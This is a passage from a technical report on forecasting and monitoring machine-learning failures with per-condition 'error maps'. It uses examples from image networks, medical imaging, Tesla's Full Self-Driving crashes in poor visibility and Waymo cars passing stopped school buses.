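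Schiff and colleagues applied these scores to 550 image networks in eight groups, all with nearly perfect accuracy on their training data. Blending two images was the alteration that worked best. In most of the groups, the scores predicted the gap between training and test accuracy better than the leading earlier measures. The results were uneven, though. On a scale where higher is better, the Gi-score for blends of images from different classes reached 34.34 for one network design trained on CIFAR-10 and only 3.03 for another trained on the same data.

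This supports recording several severities, but it is weak evidence about new data because the test images came from the same collection as the training images. The method also needs the training data, which developers of commercial models seldom release.

### Measures taken inside the network

Measurements of a network's internals might reveal weaknesses that its answers don't. Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a model's internals should be judged by whether they predict problems before they appear. Two papers from 2026 attempt such predictions for image networks.

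Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, treat a network's activations for all the images of a class as a cloud of points. They measure the cloud's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions of variation that matter for separating classes. They also measure its effective utility, which is low when the network compresses the class too much. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 that had low values of both tended to perform poorly on new classes. Chou and colleagues tested this performance by training a new final layer on each network's existing features.

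They then used the two geometric measures to choose between an older and a newer set of weights for widely used ImageNet networks. The newer weights always had higher ImageNet accuracy. The paper reports that choosing by the geometric measures gave the better set for 73% of the combinations of network and new data set, compared with 37% when choosing by ImageNet accuracy.

The two percentages seem to have different denominators. The first is 92 of 126, which covers only the 14 networks for which the measures indicated which weights were better. The second matches 67 of 180, which would cover all 20 networks on nine data sets. On the same 126 cases, ImageNet accuracy picks the better weights about a third of the time, so the geometric measures still do much better. But always choosing the older weights would be right in 85 of the 126 cases. The measures led to a different choice from that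 rule for only one network, so this comparison is little evidence of whether they can choose between models in general.

Chou and colleagues also tested corrupted images of the original classes, which is closer to what an error map covers. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor for these images, though it did not always work.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, measure how unusual a network's reasons for an answer are. They list how much each channel, a group of related activations, contributes to the network's score for the right class. They then compare this list with the average list for training images of that class:

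decision pattern shift = 1 − cosine similarity(list for this image, average list for its class)

The shift is 0 when the proportions are the same and grows as they diverge. Across several convolutional networks and data sets, its correlation with the extra loss on individual test images was at least 0.78. (Loss is the penalty that training reduces.)

That correlation is strong, but the calculation uses the test image's correct class, so it can't forecast errors on unlabelled images. Some of the correlation also follows from how the measure is defined, because the contributions add up approximately to the score for the correct class, and the loss depends on that score. A simpler version that used only the activations correlated about as strongly with the loss overall. The paper doesn't compare the measure with invariance, confidence or ordinary accuracy, so it provides no evidence that looking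 inside the network works better than testing its answers.

### Forecasting the wrong answers

None of these studies uses a model's confusion matrices or rate–distortion signatures to forecast its errors on natural data. The evidence for the most detailed kind of forecast therefore comes from related tests, such as how well the demand scales predict a language model's success on individual questions.

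Other models' errors are already a good guide to which images a model will get wrong. Suppose one network classifies 70% of photographs correctly, a better one classifies 80% correctly, and their dominance probability is 0.05, a typical value for ImageNet networks. The better network then fails on about 7% of the photographs that the weaker one gets right and on 50% of those that it gets wrong. Labelled photographs and a second network are therefore enough to find likely failures without a map. A map could also predict which wrong answers a model will give, such as B's tendency to answer "truck".

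To test this, someone would have to write down what share of the errors each wrong answer will make up before seeing the model's answers to the new photographs. A suitable score is the average of −log₂ q over all the errors, where q is the share forecast for the wrong answer the model gave, and lower scores are better. The forecast should score lower than one based on the model's confusion matrix for unchanged images and one based on other networks' errors on the new photographs.

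In B's map entry for blur, 95% of the errors on cats go to "truck" and 5% go to "dog". Suppose the tester uses these shares as the forecast for fog, where the real shares turn out to be 70% and 30%. The forecast correctly predicts that most errors go to "truck", but it scores 1.35 bits per error, which is worse than the 1 bit from an even split, because it gave "dog" too small a share. Averaging the map's shares with an even split gives 72.5% and 27.5%, which scores 0.88 bits. The tester can use hidden rows of the map to decide how much to average, but must decide before the test.

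## Error maps and failures in deployed systems

On a benchmark, the tester can check a forecast against labelled photographs. After release, labels often arrive late or never, and the first sign of a change the model doesn't tolerate may be a missed diagnosis or a crash. Investigators can then ask whether the developer had tested the failing condition and whether a tester could reasonably have added it to the error map. The failure may also have come from something that no input change represents, such as a mistake by someone working with the system. Outsiders can seldom tell what the developer had tested, because developers rarely publish results for each condition.

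### Subgroups hidden inside a diagnosis

Medical labels are often too coarse to show where a model fails. "Lung cancer", for example, covers solid tumours and subsolid ones (which look hazy on a scan), some near the centre of the lung and others near its edge. When a model does much worse on an unlabelled subset of this kind, researchers call the problem hidden stratification. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2019).

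Suppose a model detects 92% of solid tumours and 72% of subsolid ones. If nine in ten tumours are solid, it detects 90% overall, and a confusion matrix with a single row for "lung cancer" shows only that overall figure. At a clinic where half of the tumours are subsolid, detection falls to 82%, even though both kinds of tumour look the same as before.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways a tester could find this weakness before release. Schema completion adds the missing labels to the test data, so that each subset gets its own row. In error auditing, the tester searches the model's mistakes for something they share. In algorithmic measurement, a program does that search, as in slice discovery. Schema completion gives the clearest answer, but someone has to think of the subset first, and the subset may be small. In a test of 500 tumours, only 50 would be subsolid, so the 72%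 would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

Some groups are harder to test because nobody recorded the property that defines them. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), failures in medical imaging often involve marks left by one site's equipment or signs of how staff treated the patient, and developers' records don't always cover these. A drain in a chest X-ray shows that staff have already found and treated a collapsed lung. A model that had learned to detect drains could score well on the hospital's old X-rays and still miss patients who hadn't been treated yet.

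Automatic alarms may not catch such failures either. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that small differences in how staff take images can lower performance without making the images look unusual to alarms that measure distance in a network's features. It also questions whether clustering those features will help, because training encourages networks to ignore such differences. This objection is limited, because a difference that changes the answer must also change something inside the network. But the affected images might sit among those of another disease instead of forming their own cluster. Both papers make these points when reviewing earlier research, so this is weaker evidence than error counts from several hospitals would be.

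### Fog, glare and a warning system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. In mid-2021, Tesla began to replace cameras and radar with cameras alone, and it introduced software meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. Tesla had therefore identified poor visibility as a hazard well before November 2023, when a car using FSD was in a fatal crash. Tesla began developing an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported that crash to the regulator.

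The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine, in which one person died and another was injured. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's analysis suggests the update might have affected three of the nine.

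NHTSA still calls the failure an "alleged defect". Its investigation has moved to the next stage, an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. We can't calculate a failure rate from the nine crashes, because NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and nobody has published how often FSD drove through fog or glare without crashing.

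Much of the information NHTSA requested from Tesla in July 2026 would belong in an error map. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with the severity of each condition where Tesla knows it. For two versions of the warning software, it asked for the counts of true and false alarms and of correct and missed detections, which make up a two-by-two confusion matrix. It also asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the training and test data contained. Tesla had until 12 August to reply. The request doesn't show that Tesla had failed to run these tests.

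The letter also asks how long the system takes to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. An ordinary confusion matrix doesn't record this time. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 73 metres in 2.5 seconds. If a driver needs that long to react, a warning 60 metres before an obstacle comes too late, even though it counts as a correct detection in the matrix. An error map for a warning system should therefore record the time left to respond.

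Even with that column, a map of the software's errors wouldn't show how drivers respond. The letter refers to a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. More drivers could have missed the warning after that update even if the cameras and detection software performed exactly as before. To measure that effect, Tesla would have to test drivers as well as software.

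### Stopped school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Drivers in Texas, as in the rest of the country, must stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals while children get on or off. NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo in October 2025 after media reports of a violation (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo explains the failure in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company itself had to fill in. Its software already had a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

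Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. The company found the cause in October and installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

A tester could have included this condition in an error map, but photographs would not have been enough, because the cars had recognised the bus and stopped correctly. The error came from how the software then interpreted the car's own position. The test would have had to let the software control the car until the bus pulled in its stop arm. Running the same scenes on the old and new releases should then have revealed the change, if the scenes were realistic enough to trigger it. Waymo doesn't say in its report whether it ran such a test before the August release.

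The violations continued after the fix. By late January 2026, Austin's school district had documented 23, and Atlanta's had recorded nine since May 2025, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Any Atlanta cases from before the August release must have had another cause.

A later case involved an error by a remote assistant. On 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. The car's software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board, which describes it as preliminary.

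Testing the driving software on changed inputs would not have predicted the human assistant's answer. Waymo could still measure this kind of error by showing its assistants recorded scenes and tabulating their answers against the correct ones. The results would depend on both the assistants and the screen they use, so Waymo would need to repeat the test when either changes.

In December, Waymo also tested two of its cars with seven of the Austin district's buses for four hours. The district official who arranged the test told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo and the district met that month to review data on different light patterns and conditions. Such tests can fill in missing rows, but a short one will probably miss a rare failure. If a car fails at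 one stopped bus in 1,000, a test with 200 stops has an 82% chance of showing no failures, and it takes about 3,000 stops to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry to determine whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

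Neither statement shows whether the fix helped. The period after the fix is much longer than the two months before it, so most incidents could fall there even if the cars had become safer. Citations could also be absent because violations went uncited or because schools were closed for the summer. Waymo has said that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. A better test would be the number of violations per thousand encounters, counted the same way before and after November 2025.

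### A map belongs to one trained model

A network's errors can change even when the developer retrains it and changes only the random seed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that networks retrained this way can have equal test accuracy but perform differently on stress tests, which use deliberately altered or unusual inputs. They call a training procedure underspecified when many such models are equally acceptable given its data and test score.

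This can happen when two cues, such as a cat's outline and its fur, agree throughout the training data. The seed may then influence which cue the network relies on more, and nobody will notice until blur removes the fur pattern.

Suppose a developer trains model B three times, and each copy labels 95% of sharp photographs correctly. On blurred photographs the copies score 52%, 60% and 71%. The average of 61% helps judge the training procedure, but the tester has to map the copy that the developer will release. The developer can reasonably pick the 71% copy, but some of its lead may be luck, so the tester needs to check its score on new blurred photographs before adding it to the map.

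After every retraining, the tester can rerun the old images and compare the old and new versions' answers on each one. With 96 conditions, some will probably look worse by chance, so the tester should retest those conditions on new images before blocking the release.

### Estimating the mix of classes without labels

After release, the tester still sees the model's answers, which can reveal a change in the mix of inputs. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) combine these answers with the model's confusion matrix to estimate how common each class has become. They assume label shift, meaning that the classes become more or less common while the mix of inputs within each class stays the same. During a flu epidemic, for example, more patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms as before.

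Let C(i, j) be the share of class i inputs that get the answer j. Under label shift,

share of answer j = Σᵢ (true share of class i) · C(i, j)

Suppose a model answers "A" for 90% of true A inputs and 20% of true B inputs. If s is the unknown share of A, then

share of "A" answers = 0.9·s + 0.2·(1 − s)

If 55% of the model's answers are "A", s is (0.55 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 50%. This works even if the model is inaccurate or biased, as long as its confusion matrix is invertible, which means that different mixes of classes always lead to different shares of answers.

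The estimate is less precise than the answer shares, because dividing by 0.70 enlarges any error. With 1,000 new answers and an exact matrix, the 50% estimate has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. If the matrix comes from 100 examples of each class, the margin grows to about 8 points. If the model had answered "A" for 60% of A inputs and 50% of B inputs, the divisor would be 0.10 and the estimate would be almost useless.

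The equation can also show that its assumption is wrong. This model should answer "A" between 20% and 90% of the time, whatever the mix of classes. If "A" makes up 95% of 1,000 answers, the equation gives an impossible true share of 107%. The excess over 90% is too large to be chance, so either the original matrix was very inaccurate or the inputs within the classes have changed.

However, a possible share doesn't prove that the inputs are the same. Suppose fog lowers the model's rate of "A" answers on true A inputs from 90% to 60%, while the rate on true B inputs stays at 20%. With equal numbers of A and B, the model answers "A" 40% of the time, and the equation estimates the share of A at 29% instead of 50%. Because 29% is a possible share, the tester can't tell from the estimate alone that it is wrong. If the tester knows from weather records that there was fog and has a matrix for fog,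 that matrix gives the correct share, (0.40 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 50%.

Hidden subsets also break the assumption. At the clinic with more subsolid tumours, images of each kind of tumour look the same as before, but the class "lung cancer" contains a different mix of tumours. This changes the class's row in the confusion matrix, so using the old row will underestimate how common cancer is.

### Estimating errors from confidence

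A tester can also estimate the confusion matrix without labels by using the model's own probabilities. For each input, the tester adds the probability of each class to that class's row, in the column for the answer the model gave. If the model answers "A" with a probability of 82% for A and 18% for B, the input counts as 0.82 of a correct A and 0.18 of a B mistaken for A. After all the inputs are added, the share of the total that falls on the diagonal is the estimated accuracy.

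This works if the model is calibrated on the new data, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 82% are right 82% of the time. Suppose the same model always gives a probability of 82% when it answers "A" and 89% when it answers "B". These probabilities are about right when the classes are equally common. The table compares the estimates if the probabilities don't change.

| Situation | True accuracy | Estimate from label shift | Estimate from confidence |
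|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images, 50% A | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Clear images, 10% A | 81% | 81% | 87% |
| Fog, 50% A | 70% | 83% | 86% |

When class A becomes rare, only a third of the "A" answers are right, but the model still gives them a probability of 82%. The tester can correct this by first estimating the new class shares and then adjusting the probabilities to match. Both methods fail in fog, yet their results are within three points of each other, so agreement between them is poor evidence that either is right.

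Kang and colleagues found that real networks often become less confident on unfamiliar images, which would bring the confidence estimate closer to the truth by an amount that depends on the model and the change. The confidence baseline that Ng and colleagues tested on images had an average error of 4.4 points, which is good enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but not to confirm that accuracy has stayed within a point or two of its old value. An average error is also a poor guide to the worst case, since a network that treats fog as a feature of trucks could be wrong and very confident.

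### Release and monitoring

Before release, the developer should map the conditions that users will normally meet, including fog and low sun for a car. If the system acts on its own answers, the tests should cover whole sequences of events. If people are part of the process, the tests should include them too. For each row of the map, the developer should set a limit in advance beyond which the system declines to answer, slows down or hands over to a person. The developer should also test the alarm that enforces the limit, recording its timing and a separate confusion matrix.

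The developer can then release the new version to a few sites or vehicles before the rest. Waymo installed its November fix in stages over 12 days. A staged release limits the harm from a common fault, but a fault that appears once in 1,000 encounters may not show up until after thousands of encounters. The developer therefore has to choose between a slow release and one that provides little evidence about rare failures.

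After release, no single check covers everything:

| Check | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of each answer | Very little once running | Changes that leave the shares plausible |
| Average confidence | Very little, if the model gives probabilities | Confident mistakes |
| Labels for a random sample | Expert time, again and again | Rare failures |
| Complaints, citations and accident reports | Staff to investigate them | Failures that nobody notices |

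Of these methods, only labelling a random sample measures accuracy directly. To estimate an accuracy of about 90% to within 3 percentage points, the tester needs about 380 labelled inputs. A radiologist who takes five minutes per image would need about 32 hours to label that many for one hospital and one period. Estimating accuracy separately for each of four subgroups would take four times as long.

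The sample has to be random because a system's decisions can determine which labels exist. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a model flags 80 of them along with 90 healthy patients. If doctors give a follow-up test only to the flagged patients, their records will include the 90 false alarms but none of the 20 missed cases. If the hospital then retrains the model on those records, the new version won't learn from the cases the old one missed. Testing 200 randomly chosen patients from the 830 unflagged ones would find about five missed cases on average, but most of the 200 would undergo a test they don't need.

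Developers usually learn of rare failures from other sources. In Austin, cameras mounted on the buses recorded the violations. The developer should add each confirmed failure to the map as a new row and rerun the other rows on the repaired version, since a repair can cause new faults. The developer also needs a count of ordinary encounters to tell a falling failure rate from a month with fewer encounters.

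Until the repair has passed its tests, the developer can stop using the system in the conditions where it fails. Austin's school district asked Waymo to do this from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., School Transportation News reports. Waymo refused the request, which would have taken its cars off the road for more than eight hours a day.
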